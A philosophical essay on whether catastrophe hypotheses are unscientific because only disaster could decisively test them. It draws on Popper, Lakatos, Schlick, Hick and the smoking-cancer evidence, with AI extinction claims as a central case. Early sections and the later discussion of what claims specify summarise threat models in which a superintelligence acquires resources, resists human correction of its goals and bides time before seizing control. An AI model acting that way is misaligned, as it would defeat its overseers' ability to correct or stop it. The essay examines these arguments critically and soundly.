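# Are hypotheses unscientific if only a catastrophe could decisively test them?

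## The charge that catastrophe claims are unscientific

A catastrophe hypothesis is a claim that some action or event would cause a global disaster. Critics of the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva that started up in 2008, feared that its collisions would create a microscopic black hole that would swallow the Earth. Atmospheric scientists have argued since the early 1980s that smoke from cities burning in a large nuclear war would block sunlight and cool the ground until harvests failed around the world, an outcome they call nuclear winter. Some AI researchers expect that a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, would escape human control and wipe out humanity.

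The most direct way to settle any of these claims is to do what people fear and see what happens. Some critics of AI risk arguments conclude that such claims are unscientific and that nobody should base policy on them.

The AI hypothesis involves more steps than the other two. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) lay out the usual reasoning in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. Designers find it hard to specify exactly what they want from a system. A system can reach almost any goal more easily if it keeps running and acquires resources, so a capable AI would probably try to do both. An AI able to improve itself might pass human ability quickly. If people then noticed that its goals were wrong and tried to correct it, the AI would resist, and it would be better at planning than they are.

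### Andreessen's questions

The best-known version of the charge comes from Marc Andreessen, who co-created the Mosaic web browser and co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. In his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, he first argues that AI has no goals and no wish to kill anyone, because it is mathematics and code that people build and own, and it has not evolved to fight for survival. He then objects to how people who fear AI argue. He writes that they think everyone must take a precautionary stance because nobody can rule out a catastrophe. He calls their position "non-scientific" and asks, "What is the testable hypothesis? What would falsify the hypothesis?" He also asks how anyone would know that a danger zone was approaching, and complains that the main answer he hears is "You can't prove it won't happen!"

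Andreessen explained his standard a few weeks later in Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI*. Science, he said, involves proposing a hypothesis along with a test that can show it is false if it is. In the books he had read, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, he had found no such hypotheses and no metrics, only extrapolation, in places over billions of years. He didn't object to speculation as a pastime, but he thought nobody should settle practical questions by speculation alone.

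The interviewer then asked for the testable hypothesis behind Andreessen's own view. Andreessen pointed to the chatbots of the day and asked, "Are they seizing control of their computers and declaring themselves emperor of earth?" Earlier, he had made a similar argument about morality. He said believers in AI doom hold that a superintelligence would pursue a simple-minded goal and be incapable of moral reasoning, and that anyone could disprove this immediately by arguing through a moral question with a language model.

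These answers are hard to reconcile with the charge. If the conduct of a 2023 chatbot counts against the hypothesis, then the hypothesis has consequences that people can check. A defender would presumably reply that the claim concerns systems far more capable than any chatbot of 2023, and that a system might discuss ethics well without acting on it. The reply is fair, but Andreessen could then repeat his complaint and ask what evidence would count, short of the dangerous system itself. An extrapolation gap is the distance between the conditions in which people have tested a claim and the conditions in which it must hold. For superintelligence, that gap may be very wide.

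Milton Mueller, who teaches public policy at Georgia Tech, objects to the concept of artificial general intelligence (AGI) rather than to the lack of a decisive test. He regards AGI as an unscientific myth, and his 2025 article in the *Journal of Cyber Policy* is titled *Artificial General Intelligence: The illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance*. According to Georgia Tech's account of the article, part of the problem is that nobody could agree on a definition. Definitions do differ. That account describes AGI as an all-powerful, fully autonomous superintelligence, whereas Swoboda and colleagues mean a system that performs well across a wide range of tasks, much as humans do. Predictions of disaster from these two kinds of system are separate hypotheses, and evidence against one may not count against the other.

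A vague claim is hard to test because nobody can say which observations would contradict it, but authors can fix this by choosing a definition and keeping to it. Running the test remains dangerous even after they have defined every term, and this danger makes catastrophe hypotheses a special case. It is also why the charge persists. The start-up Mechanize renewed the charge in a November 2025 essay, and the paper *Extinction Risks from AI: Invisible to Science?* raises a related worry without dismissing the risk.

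In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to extract chains of reasoning, including unspoken premises, from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. Two human coders checked the chains of thirty speakers. When the researchers compared optimists and pessimists about extinction from AI, they found that the two camps disagreed about forecasts and causes but rarely about present facts. For instance, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy agree on the current state of the technology, and both find extinction unacceptable. They disagree mostly about how fast capability will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure. Podcast guests are not a sample of expert opinion, but the finding fits the rest of the debate. The availability of tests matters because a good test normally settles disagreements about causes. If the charge is right,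 nobody will get such a test in time.

### The argument in six steps

Swoboda and colleagues observe that critics of existential risk have made their case mostly in the media, and that scholars have seldom set it out with explicit premises. They do this themselves for three popular arguments, such as the one that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI is doing already. Untestability is not among the three. Andreessen does not spell out every premise either, but a full version of the charge would go something like this:

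1. A hypothesis is scientific only if people can test it.
2. Only conditions that risk the catastrophe would decide whether this hypothesis is true.
3. Nobody can create those conditions, or nobody may.
4. So nobody can test the hypothesis.
5. So the hypothesis is not science.
6. So people may ignore it.

Andreessen asserts something close to steps 1, 5 and 6. In place of steps 2 to 4, he says only that he looked for testable hypotheses and found none, which is a weaker claim than step 4. A literature that contained no tests in 2023 might contain several a few years later, if someone thought of them. Steps 2 and 3 are meant to show that waiting will not help, because the only decisive test is one that nobody can or should run.

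Andreessen would probably resist step 3. He told Stratechery that engineers and scientists build a thing, test it, learn its risks along the way and then work out how to contain them, as people have done with every earlier technology. This method assumes that the builders survive their mistakes. Yampolskiy rejects that assumption in the chain of reasoning that Koçak and colleagues extracted from his interview, where he says that a victim of a computer break-in can recover and try again, but extinction allows no second chance.

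A more basic difficulty is that the argument uses "test" in two senses. Step 1 sounds like common sense because people read it loosely, as saying that a scientific hypothesis should face some sort of check, which it should. Step 2, however, is about what would *decide* the matter, and by step 4 "test" means a decisive test, one whose result would settle whether the hypothesis is true. Much science relies on partial tests, which provide evidence about a hypothesis, or about one link in it, without settling it. For example, the decisive test of the claim that a certain bridge would collapse under a thousand tonnes is to load the bridge with that weight and watch. Engineers can test the claim partially, without risking the bridge, by pulling samples of its steel apart in a laboratory, loading a scale model and measuring how far the real deck bends under ordinary traffic.

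If "test" means any test, including a partial one, step 1 is plausible, but steps 2 and 3 no longer lead to step 4. To reach step 4, a critic would have to show that nothing short of the catastrophe bears on the hypothesis at all. That is a much stronger claim than step 2, and it has to be argued case by case. If "test" means a decisive test throughout, the reasoning from step 2 to step 4 works, but step 1 becomes the claim that science contains only hypotheses people can decisively test. Critics have to defend one of these two strong premises to reach their conclusion. The argument as it stands looks persuasive because step 1 is plausible under the first meaning of "test" and the later steps work under the second.

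The argument also counts against reassuring claims that its users may want to keep. A decisive test of whether a superintelligence would destroy humanity would settle the question either way. If nobody can run such a test, then by the same reasoning the claim that it would not destroy humanity is also unscientific. Andreessen's forecast that AI may save the world is not obviously exempt.

If people may ignore whatever is not science, then under step 6 they may ignore both the warning and the reassurance, and they still have to decide whether to build the machine. Step 6 also needs the premise that only scientific claims deserve weight in a decision. Andreessen offers a similar premise when he rules out deciding on speculation alone, but "not science" does not mean "mere speculation". The physicist Alvin Weinberg coined the word "trans-science" for questions that people can ask of science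 but that science cannot answer, and he had pressing matters of public policy in mind.

### What philosophers have asked of a science

Step 1 relies on a demarcation criterion, a rule for telling science from non-science. Philosophers have proposed several and they do not agree.

Andreessen's vocabulary comes from Karl Popper, who published his proposal for describing science without induction in the 1930s. Norton (2024) recounts in *The Rise and Fall of Karl Popper's Anti-inductivism* that Popper began with David Hume's problem about induction, the inference from cases people have observed to cases they have not. Hume had argued that every such inference assumes that the future will resemble the past, and that experience cannot prove this without assuming it first. Popper accepted the argument. In his account, scientists conjecture a theory, deduce a prediction from it and compare the prediction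 with experience. If the prediction fails, they discard the theory. If it succeeds, they may call the theory corroborated, which means only that it has survived a severe test, not that it has become more probable.

On this view, scientific theories differ from others in being falsifiable, which means that each is logically incompatible with at least one possible observation. Popper later stressed that falsifiability is a property of a statement's logical form, so whether a claim is scientific does not depend on whether anyone has built the instrument to test it. A catastrophe hypothesis therefore meets Popper's criterion if some conceivable observation would contradict it. For the fear about the collider, one such observation would be that the Earth is still there after the machine has run for years.

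Popper's view of science conflicts with one of Andreessen's own arguments. Andreessen takes comfort from the fact that people learned to live with earlier technologies, from fire and the wheel to gunpowder and microchips. This reasoning is inductive, and a strict Popperian could not count a long run of benign technologies as making the next one more likely to be benign. Norton thinks Popper is wrong here, because science is inductive throughout. He points out that the US National Academy of Sciences, in defending evolutionary theory, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, in defending climate science, relied throughout on inductive arguments from accumulated evidence. Norton adds that philosophers of science largely dismissed or ignored Popper's criterion when it appeared, and that it later grew popular among scientists, who found it useful. That popularity may be why an engineer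 like Andreessen could cite it as the definition of science.

Imre Lakatos, a colleague of Popper's at the London School of Economics, thought that scientists do not, and should not, drop a theory at its first failed prediction. An astronomer cannot predict where a planet will appear tonight from Newton's laws alone. The prediction also needs auxiliary assumptions, such as the masses of other bodies or the bending of light in the air, and if it fails, any of these may be at fault. Lakatos therefore judged whole research programmes over time. A programme has a core that its members hold fixed and a belt of auxiliary assumptions that they adjust. It is progressive if the adjustments lead to new predictions and some of these come true, and degenerating if they only explain failures away afterwards. Edmond Halley used Newton's theory to correctly predict the return of a comet. According to Lakatos,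 Marxists predicted revolution in the most industrialised countries and then found reasons why it had come in Russia.

Lakatos's criterion judges a theory by its record of predictions. To meet it, people who expect disaster from AI would have to predict something new about systems well short of superintelligence, and be right some of the time. Explaining how each new system fits their view after its release would not count.

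In "The Demise of the Demarcation Problem" (1983), Larry Laudan argued that no proposed criterion separates the accepted sciences from everything else. He was especially critical of Popper's, which counts any crank claim as scientific if it can be refuted. The claim that the Earth is flat qualifies, since a voyage round the globe contradicts it. This objection is as much a problem for defenders of catastrophe hypotheses as for their critics, because showing that a claim is falsifiable does very little to make it believable. Laudan wanted to drop the word "unscientific" and ask instead whether a belief is well founded. On his view, step 5 of the argument adds nothing useful, but anyone who holds a catastrophe hypothesis must still give evidence for it.

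The philosopher Sebastian Lutz has replied that Laudan asked for too much, because one condition might be necessary for science and a different one sufficient. The reply matters for the charge because the "only if" in step 1 states just a necessary condition. A critic of catastrophe claims therefore does not need a complete definition of science, only one condition that is necessary for science and that catastrophe hypotheses fail to meet.

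Later writers have mostly given up on finding a single rule that separates science from pseudoscience, but they still draw the distinction. In his entry on pseudoscience in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, Sven Ove Hansson discusses the many lists of warning signs that philosophers and scientists have compiled, which include deference to authority, handpicked examples, and disregard of refuting information. Another sign is a refusal to test a theory *although it is possible to test it*, which faults the conduct of the theory's supporters rather than the lack of a test. Hansson himself calls a claim pseudoscientific if it deals with matters that science covers, is too unreliable to trust, and belongs to a doctrine whose leading supporters present it as the most reliable knowledge on the subject. By that standard, much depends on whether a researcher offers a catastrophe hypothesis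 as a rough estimate with large uncertainties or announces it as established.

Massimo Pigliucci, who edited a 2013 volume on the subject with Maarten Boudry, treats science as a family of activities with overlapping similarities but no single feature common to all. He classifies fields by their degree of theoretical understanding and of empirical knowledge. Someone who holds a catastrophe hypothesis would then have to show how well developed its theory is and how much evidence supports that theory. The answers could differ greatly between hypotheses about a black hole in Geneva, a nuclear winter and a superintelligence that nobody has built.

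## Tests that are impossible, infeasible or forbidden

Step 3 of the argument holds that nobody can create the conditions for a decisive test of a catastrophe hypothesis, or that nobody is allowed to. The first obstacle may disappear if someone builds the missing equipment, perhaps within ten years, but having the equipment wouldn't justify a test that would kill the people running it.

### Why a test may be unavailable

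Moritz Schlick, who led the Vienna Circle of logical positivists, thought philosophers worried too much about questions nobody can answer. *Unanswerable Questions* (Schlick, 1935) gives a few harmless examples, such as how Plato spent the morning he turned fifty, what Homer weighed when he began the *Iliad*, and whether a three-inch piece of silver shaped like a fish lies on the far side of the Moon.

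Schlick held that all three have answers in principle, because anyone can describe what would settle them. Somebody could have put Homer on a scale, and a traveller could go round the Moon and look. Only accidents stand in the way: no notes of Plato's day survive, and the Moon is far off and always turns the same side towards the Earth. Schlick was sure that the trip would never take place. In 1959 a Soviet probe photographed the far side, and in 1968 three American astronauts flew round it. The sentence about the silver fish meant the same in 1968 as it had in 1935, and all that had changed was the equipment. (Nobody has looked for the fish, which would be too small for the cameras now in lunar orbit to pick out.)

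Four things can prevent a test. There may be no observation that could contradict the claim, as with "It will rain or not rain here tomorrow", an example from Popper's *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1959). The laws of nature may make the observation impossible, as they seem to for a galaxy so distant that its light will never reach the Earth. People may lack the means, as they lacked a spacecraft in 1935. Or they may have the means, but using them would be wrong or disastrous.

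What could make a claim testable depends on why it can't be tested now. If the claim rules nothing out, its author has to rewrite it. If physics bars the observation, the claim can be tested only if physicists have got the law wrong. If the means are missing, engineers can supply them, given time and money. A moral objection can last as long as the test remains dangerous, but it stops only people who respect it.

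Schlick's categories are coarser. In 1935 he grouped physical laws and the lack of spacecraft together as "empirical" obstacles, and contrasted both with logical impossibility. In *Meaning and verification* he separated them, calling anything empirically possible if it doesn't contradict the laws of nature, whatever people can actually do. He never had a category for tests that people could run but shouldn't, although one of his examples belongs there. He argued that whether we survive death is a meaningful question, and that dying is one way for a person to find out.

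Nuclear winter is a clear case of a hypothesis that people have the means to test but must not, since the weapons and the cities already exist. The collider was a similar case in 2008 for anyone who believed it could cause a catastrophe, because the machine was ready to be switched on. Nobody yet knows how to build a superintelligence, so for now the obstacle to that test is practical. If someone learns how, the obstacle becomes moral, perhaps without anyone noticing at the time. A moral obstacle may also fail to prevent the test. Doctors don't infect patients with a deadly disease to see what happens, but a company could build a superintelligence to sell it, and so run the decisive test without intending to.

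The word "may" in step 3 also creates a problem for the critic. If building a superintelligence to see whether it kills everyone is wrong only because the hypothesis might be true, then anyone who forbids the test already gives the hypothesis some credence. That critic can't go on to step 6 and tell people to ignore the hypothesis, because ignoring it would remove their only reason to refrain from the test. Andreessen, who would go ahead and build, is at least consistent on this point. The problem doesn't arise for nuclear winter. Burning a hundred cities would be monstrous whether or not the smoke cooled the climate, so a critic can forbid that test and still think the hypothesis worthless.

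### Falsifiable and falsified

Schlick was trying to identify which sentences have meaning, while Popper was trying to identify which belong to science, and Popper complained that readers kept mistaking his criterion for a theory of meaning. The claim that there is a silver fish on the far side of the Moon meets both criteria. The far side is finite, so a complete search that found no fish would contradict the claim.

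Popper called a statement a potential falsifier of a theory if it describes an observation that the theory rules out, whether or not anyone has ever made that observation. "All ravens are black" is falsifiable because "the raven in this cage is white" contradicts it, and it would still be falsifiable if every raven that ever lived were black.

People falsify a theory by accepting a statement that contradicts it and rejecting the theory as a result. Popper thought that a few stray reports were not enough, and that scientists should count a theory as falsified only when they have found an effect that others can reproduce. For example, a family of white ravens in the New York zoo would falsify the theory that all ravens are black. When J. H. Woodger asked how often anyone must actually reproduce such an effect, Popper replied that in some cases no one has to. A visitor who comes to check on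 the ravens and hears that they have died can still question witnesses and read documents.

He had good reasons to keep the two apart. Falsification is never conclusive, because a scientist can always call the measurement unreliable or add an assumption that reconciles the theory with the result. No theory would count as scientific if it had to be conclusively refutable. Popper admitted that logic can't prevent scientists from rescuing a theory in these ways, so he proposed rules of method, such as accepting a new auxiliary assumption only if it makes the theory more open to refutation.

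Testing also has to stop somewhere, because every observation scientists use in a test is a claim that somebody could check, and the check would rest on further claims, without end. Popper therefore couldn't demand that scientists test each statement before they accept it. He demanded only that each be "capable of being tested", and he refused to admit statements that people can't test "for logical reasons".

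The statement "The arsenals burned a hundred cities and the next summer was as warm as usual" contradicts the hypothesis of nuclear winter whether or not governments ban nuclear war, so a ban is not a logical obstacle to falsifying the hypothesis. On the logical half of Popper's view, then, step 3 can be entirely true of a hypothesis without making it any less scientific.

### Smoking and lung cancer

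Medical researchers in the 1950s could not ethically run an experiment to test whether smoking causes lung cancer. Many studies had found that smokers developed the disease far more often than other people. Ronald Fisher, the statistician who had done most to establish the randomised experiment, objected that smoking and cancer might have a common cause. Some people might inherit a constitution that inclined them both to smoke and to develop lung cancer, in which case giving up cigarettes would not protect them.

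Vandenbroucke, Broadbent and Pearce (2016) say in *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* that only a randomised trial of smoking, running from youth into middle and old age, could refute outright the idea that smokers get more cancer because of their constitution. If chance decides who smokes, that constitution will be about equally common among smokers and abstainers, so it can't explain why one group gets more cancer. But no doctor could order a random half of a school class to take up a habit that might kill them.

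The trial would also have taken decades. Peto (1976), in *The Biology of Cancer*, summarises the conventional model, in which the incidence of lung cancer rises with the fourth or fifth power of the time since a person started smoking. On this model, a smoker's risk after forty years would be sixteen to thirty-two times the risk after twenty, so the first two decades of a trial would have revealed little.

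Researchers relied on two weaker designs. In a case-control study, they ask people with lung cancer and comparable people without it about their past smoking. In a cohort study, they record the smoking habits of healthy people and wait to see what they die of. *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer*, a history of the US Surgeon General's 1964 review of the results, reports a summary odds ratio of 5.43 across 25 case-control studies. The odds of having smoked were therefore more than five times as high for the patients as for the others. Ratios in individual studies ranged from 0.8 to 35.4, and all but two studies found a statistically significant link. The history also reports that in seven cohort studies, smokers died of lung cancer at 10.8 times the rate of non-smokers, with a range from 4.9 to 20.2.

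The American Tobacco Company conducted two further studies, which found no excess deaths among tobacco workers. The Surgeon General's committee dismissed both for major defects. The studies compared the workers with the general population, which includes people too ill to hold a job, and had no record of which workers smoked.

None of these ratios directly rules out Fisher's explanation, because people in every study had chosen whether to smoke, so the smokers might have differed from the non-smokers all along. In 1959 the statistician Jerome Cornfield and five colleagues responded to Fisher, in part by calculating how strong a hidden common cause would have to be to produce such ratios.

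Suppose that smoking does nothing and the constitution does everything. Let *p* be the share of smokers who have the constitution and *q* the smaller share of non-smokers who have it. Let *a* be the cancer rate among people with the constitution and *b* the lower rate among people without it. The cancer rate of smokers divided by that of non-smokers is then

[*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*] / [*qa* + (1 − *q*)*b*].

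If people without the constitution never get lung cancer, *b* is zero and the ratio is *p*/*q*. If some of them do get it, the ratio moves closer to 1. The ratio therefore can't exceed *p*/*q*, so the constitution must be more common among smokers by at least the same factor as lung cancer is. With the cohort figure of 10.8, a constitution found in 5% of non-smokers would have to be found in at least 54% of smokers. One found in 10% of non-smokers couldn't explain the figure, because 108% of smokers would need to have it. Fisher had not identified any trait that came close. One may still exist, but having to meet this specific requirement makes it rather unlikely.

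Vandenbroucke and colleagues think the time trends did the most to discredit Fisher's hypothesis. Lung cancer increased greatly within a few decades, after smoking had become widespread. Genes don't spread through a population that fast. If an inherited constitution were to blame, people prone to lung cancer would have taken up the new habit, but no more of them would have fallen ill than before. Peto grants that better diagnosis exaggerated the recorded increase, but still attributes most of it to cigarettes.

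A trend over time is weak evidence by itself, since many things besides cigarettes became common in the same decades. Here it was valuable because it was evidence against the one rival explanation that the other studies couldn't exclude. Cornfield and colleagues also drew on work outside epidemiology. Pathologists had found abnormal tissue and early cancers in smokers' lungs, doctors had long known that chimney sweeps, who worked in soot, were prone to cancer, and experimenters had produced tumours in animals by applying high doses of tobacco tar to their skin. An inherited taste for cigarettes doesn't explain the tumours in these animals.

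The nearest thing to the forbidden trial was a study of identical twins in which only one of each pair smoked. Identical twins share their genes, so an inherited constitution can't account for a difference between them. The study found more lung cancer among the smokers, but it appeared in 1996, decades after the dispute had ended for nearly everyone.

P. R. J. Burch, of the General Infirmary in Leeds, still denied in a 1975 book that smoking was the main cause of lung cancer. In *The Biology of Cancer*, replying to Peto's hostile review, he repeated the book's statement that evidence about inhaling "cannot provide definitive tests of all causal hypotheses". He may well have been right about inhaling, but by then the case against cigarettes didn't depend on any one line of evidence being definitive. Cornfield had proposed a different standard in 1959, writing that a question is settled if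 only one hypothesis can explain all the evidence, even if none of it comes from an experiment.

The example shows that a hypothesis can still be testable when its decisive test is forbidden. Epidemiologists were not allowed to cause the harm, but they could count deaths among the many thousands of people who had already suffered it. The example is less helpful for defending hypotheses about human extinction, which has no past cases to count. Whether enough indirect evidence exists for a catastrophe hypothesis depends on the hypothesis, and some may have very little.

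### Is testability in principle too cheap?

Suppose someone claims that drilling fifty kilometres into the Earth's crust would set off eruptions that end all life. Drilling a hole that deep without causing eruptions would falsify the claim, so it meets Popper's logical criterion as well as the nuclear winter hypothesis does. Nobody can drill that deep today, and if anybody could, people who believed the claim would urge them not to. Anyone can protect a claim in this way by adding that testing it would cause a disaster. A critic might say that if the drilling claim counts as testable in principle, then testability in principle is too weak a standard to be useful.

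Popper would have agreed with much of this. He said that his requirement had two parts, a logical criterion and a rule about method, and that the logical part was not enough. He wrote that even classical mechanics stops being science when people think their job is to defend it against all criticism. He compared science to a game and said that people who won't expose their ideas to "the hazard of refutation" are not playing it. He also thought that an idea can be too far ahead of the science of its day. Atomism existed for centuries as metaphysics, and in his view it became scientific only when experiments could decide between it and a rival. A critic can therefore fairly quote Popper against anyone who relies on the logical criterion alone.

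The rule about method doesn't require someone who fears a catastrophe to bring it about. Popper asked scientists to look for ways in which their theories might fail, and a person can do that without running the one ruinous test. The researchers who blamed cigarettes never ran their trial, but they did test their hypothesis in ways it could have failed. Lung cancer might have stayed level while smoking spread, or tar might have turned out harmless to animals. The believer in the deadly borehole could similarly say what a hole of ten or twelve kilometres should reveal about pressure and heat if the theory is right. If the believer won't name any such consequence, or names one and then explains the failure away, critics can fairly complain about how the believer treats the claim. They have to make that complaint about particular people and particular claims, because it doesn't follow from the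 danger of the decisive test.

Some definitions of testability add a condition of feasibility, so that a counterexample must be logically possible and people must also be able in practice to observe it if it exists. The condition is reasonable for deciding what to work on next, and no funding body would have paid for a search for Schlick's fish in 1935. It is an odd condition to put on science itself, because a claim that needed a rocket to test it would become scientific only when somebody finished the rocket. It also fails to exclude the cases that worry the critic most. Doctors could have found teenagers and cigarettes for the trial of smoking, and nuclear winter is just as feasible to test today. To exclude these cases, the definition would have to require that the test be *permissible* as well, and then whether a claim about the atmosphere is scientific would depend on the morality of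 war.

The condition works better if it requires some feasible and acceptable test rather than the decisive one. The link between smoking and cancer then qualifies easily. The drilling claim fails until its author derives something checkable from it. Each catastrophe hypothesis would have to qualify on its own.

Defenders of such hypotheses can also concede that testability in principle is easy to achieve and deny that this matters, because falsifiability only makes a claim worth considering. On this view, *high confidence* in a claim that nobody can check in practice deserves suspicion. This view has merit, because weather forecasters learn how much to trust themselves by regularly finding out the next day whether they were right. Someone who forecasts the end of the world gets no such correction, and neither does someone who forecasts that a new technology will turn out fine, at least until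 it is too late to use it. If either of them claims to be 99% sure, listeners may reasonably ask how they arrived at that number.

But the rule is too strict as it stands. Doctors are nearly certain that a thousand times the lethal dose of cyanide would kill anyone who swallowed it, and nobody will ever run that trial either. Their confidence is justified because they know how the poison works and what smaller doses do, and nothing suggests that the effect reverses at higher doses. By 1964, high confidence that cigarettes are harmful was also justified, with no trial in prospect. Confidence is therefore suspect when it goes beyond the indirect evidence, and the amount of that evidence has to be established in each case. A wide extrapolation gap should lower confidence.

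The rule also applies to people who sound modest. Someone who puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a thousand is 99.9% confident that it won't happen. If the decisive test is unavailable, that estimate needs as much support as a confident prediction of catastrophe, and dismissing the hypothesis as untestable provides none.

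## What different catastrophe claims rule out

People who fear AI don't all claim the same thing. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, the essay in which Mechanize renewed the charge, complain that they have no standard argument to respond to and no single text that unites the people who worry about AI safety. This matters because only a definite statement can be falsifiable or unfalsifiable, and two statements of the same fear can differ completely in what they rule out. Here are five:

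| Claim | What would contradict it | Who could observe that |
|---|---|---|
| "Any superintelligence built by present methods would kill everyone." | Somebody builds one by present methods, and people are still alive afterwards | The survivors |
| "Some AI will one day kill everyone." | Humanity dies out from another cause | At most, the last people to die |
| "Some AI will kill everyone by the end of 2050." | Somebody is alive on 1 January 2051 | Anyone alive that day |
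| "There is a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone by 2100." | No single outcome | Nobody |
| "AI could kill everyone." | No event, only a proof that it is impossible | Whoever finds the proof |

### Refutation without confirmation

The claim about any superintelligence is close to the view of the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In its 2024 communications strategy, MIRI wrote that only a worldwide shutdown of frontier AI development would prevent misaligned systems smarter than humans from destroying humanity. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of MIRI, titled their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

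The claim that any superintelligence built by today's methods would kill everyone covers every member of a class, as "all ravens are black" does, so one counterexample would contradict it. If a company built such a system next year and billions of people were still alive a decade later, they could see that the claim appeared false.

No human could observe that a prediction that everyone will die had come true, though people might live through most of the disaster and guess how it would end. MIRI takes a similar view of demonstrations. It doesn't plan to build demos of frightening AI abilities, partly because it thinks that by the time anyone can demonstrate the most worrying ones, "it will be too late".

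This problem arises only for claims that AI will kill everyone. If AI killed nine people in ten, the roughly 800 million survivors could confirm an earlier prediction of those deaths.

The philosopher of religion John Hick described the opposite case in 1960, in reply to philosophers who thought religious statements were meaningless because no experience could verify them. He imagined two people travelling the same road, one convinced that it leads to a Celestial City and the other that it leads nowhere. They expect the same hills and bends, so nothing they meet along the way settles the argument, but when they turn the last corner they will find out who was right. Hick called this "eschatological verification", after the branch of theology that deals with the end of things.

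Schlick remarked that dying is one way to find out whether we survive death. Hick pointed out that dying could verify survival but not refute it, because if nobody wakes up after death, nobody learns that the claim was false. He also gave an example from mathematics, the claim that the decimal digits of π contain three sevens in a row. Finding the sevens would verify the claim, but checking a million digits without finding them would not refute it, because they could come later.

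A claim about an afterlife can be verified if it is true but can't be falsified if it is false. The claim that any superintelligence would kill us can be falsified if it is false, but humans, at least, couldn't verify it if it is true. Since Popper's criterion is falsifiability, a critic can fairly use it against Hick's traveller but not against someone who makes the claim about superintelligence.

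The two cases differ in one way that helps the critic. Everyone dies and so reaches the last corner in Hick's parable, but a superintelligence may never be built. If it isn't, nothing will ever contradict the claim that it would have killed us. People who believe the claim naturally hope it is never built.

### What the claim must specify

Suppose a company switches on a superintelligence in 2040 and everyone is well in 2045. Someone who predicted a catastrophe could say that the machine is waiting until it controls enough factories. That might be true, but they could say the same at any later date.

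Without a time limit, the claim that any superintelligence would kill everyone resembles "every metal melts at some temperature". A bar of tungsten that is still solid at 3,000 degrees Celsius doesn't contradict this, because it melts at about 3,400. It would refute "every metal melts below 3,000 degrees". "Any superintelligence would kill everyone within ten years" could be refuted in the same way. Any limit will be somewhat arbitrary, but believers can at least say how long they expect a hostile machine to wait, and why.

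The claim also needs a criterion for "superintelligence" that doesn't depend on what the machine goes on to do. Otherwise, if a machine leaves people alive, believers can say it wasn't capable enough to count, which makes the claim true by definition. "Far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks" is vague enough to allow this. A better criterion would list the tasks and the margin before anyone switched the machine on. "Present methods" also needs to be defined in advance, or believers could explain away a good outcome by saying the engineers had used a new training technique.

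Someone who rejects the claim that any superintelligence built by present methods would kill everyone may mean only that at least one would leave somebody alive. A single such machine would prove this, and there would be people around to see it. A machine that killed everyone wouldn't refute it, because a different one might have left survivors, although nobody would be alive to try another.

Optimists usually mean the stronger claim that *no* superintelligence would kill everyone. Human extinction caused by an AI would contradict this, so the claim is falsifiable in Popper's logical sense, but no human could report the result. A long series of harmless superintelligences wouldn't prove it, since the next one might be different. The pessimist's claim is also universal, but people could live to see it refuted.

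### "One day", "by 2050" and "could"

"Some AI will one day kill everyone" doesn't specify which AI or when. People alive in the year 3000 couldn't refute it, because the fatal AI might arrive in 3001. Popper held that a statement isn't falsifiable if it says only that a certain thing exists somewhere at some time. This claim is close to that kind, but it also requires people to be alive when the AI arrives. If an asteroid killed everyone first, the claim would be false, and people who saw the asteroid coming might realize this before they died.

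Adding a date makes the claim easy to refute. If anyone is alive on 1 January 2051, "some AI will kill everyone by the end of 2050" is false, and no one needs a definition of superintelligence to see that. But this doesn't refute the undated claim, and a believer can pick a new date. Someone who does so every time the old date passes is defending the undated claim. A believer can also keep the date and reinterpret the event. The followers of the American preacher William Miller expected Christ to return on 22 October 1844. When he didn't, many of them gave up, but some concluded that the date was right and that the event had taken place in heaven.

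A person can also believe that any superintelligence would be fatal without believing that disaster will come by 2050. MIRI campaigns for a worldwide halt, presumably because it thinks a halt is possible. If governments imposed one and no disaster came by 2050, the prediction about 2050 would be false, but the claim that any superintelligence would be fatal would remain untested.

The claim "AI could kill everyone" is compatible with everything that might happen, including a million years of harmless AI, so only theory could contradict it. Physicists can dismiss a machine that runs forever without fuel because it would violate the conservation of energy. Nobody has found a comparable law that prevents an AI from killing everyone.

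The strength of this claim depends on what "could" means. If it means only that the idea isn't self-contradictory, the claim is true but uninformative. It might also mean that the laws of nature allow such a machine, which is a substantive claim about the world. Often, though, the speaker means that the chance is high enough to worry about, which is a claim about probability.

Matthew Barnett, who wrote the Mechanize essay with two others, distinguished these claims in a comment on MIRI's strategy. He accepts that superintelligence is possible and that it could be dangerous, but he disagrees with several people at MIRI about how likely disaster is this century. They seem to him to put the chance above 80% unless the world pauses AI development, while he puts it below 20%. An argument that AI *could* kill everyone therefore does not count against his position. People in these debates often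 make the mistake of asserting that disaster is nearly certain and then, when someone objects, defending only the claim that it could happen.

### What a 10% chance rules out

Many people who worry about AI estimate the probability of a catastrophe. The essay *ASI existential risk* quotes Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, as putting the probability that AI "turns out catastrophic" at about 20%. As quoted, his estimate doesn't include a date by which the catastrophe would happen or define what would count as one.

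But even a precise version, such as "there is a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone by 2100", doesn't rule out either survival or extinction. The forecaster thinks people will probably still be alive in 2101, but allows for the possibility that they won't be.

Likewise, "This coin is fair" is logically compatible with a thousand heads in a row, although a fair coin would produce that only about once in 10³⁰¹ attempts. This was a problem for Popper, because physics contains many statements about probability and he didn't want to exclude them from science. He conceded that logic alone couldn't make them falsifiable, so he proposed a rule of method. Scientists should treat extremely improbable results as ruled out, and reject a probability if they can repeatedly produce frequencies far from it. Under that rule, they would reject the claim that a coin is fair if it kept landing heads.

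The rule needs many trials, but humanity can die out only once. Richard von Mises, a mathematician who defined probability as the frequency of a result in a long series, said that one particular person's probability of death had no meaning. He would presumably have said the same about human extinction. Popper later argued that a single experimental arrangement can have a built-in tendency, or propensity, to produce a certain result. Others treat such probabilities as degrees of belief, which a person might reveal by the odds they would accept on a bet.

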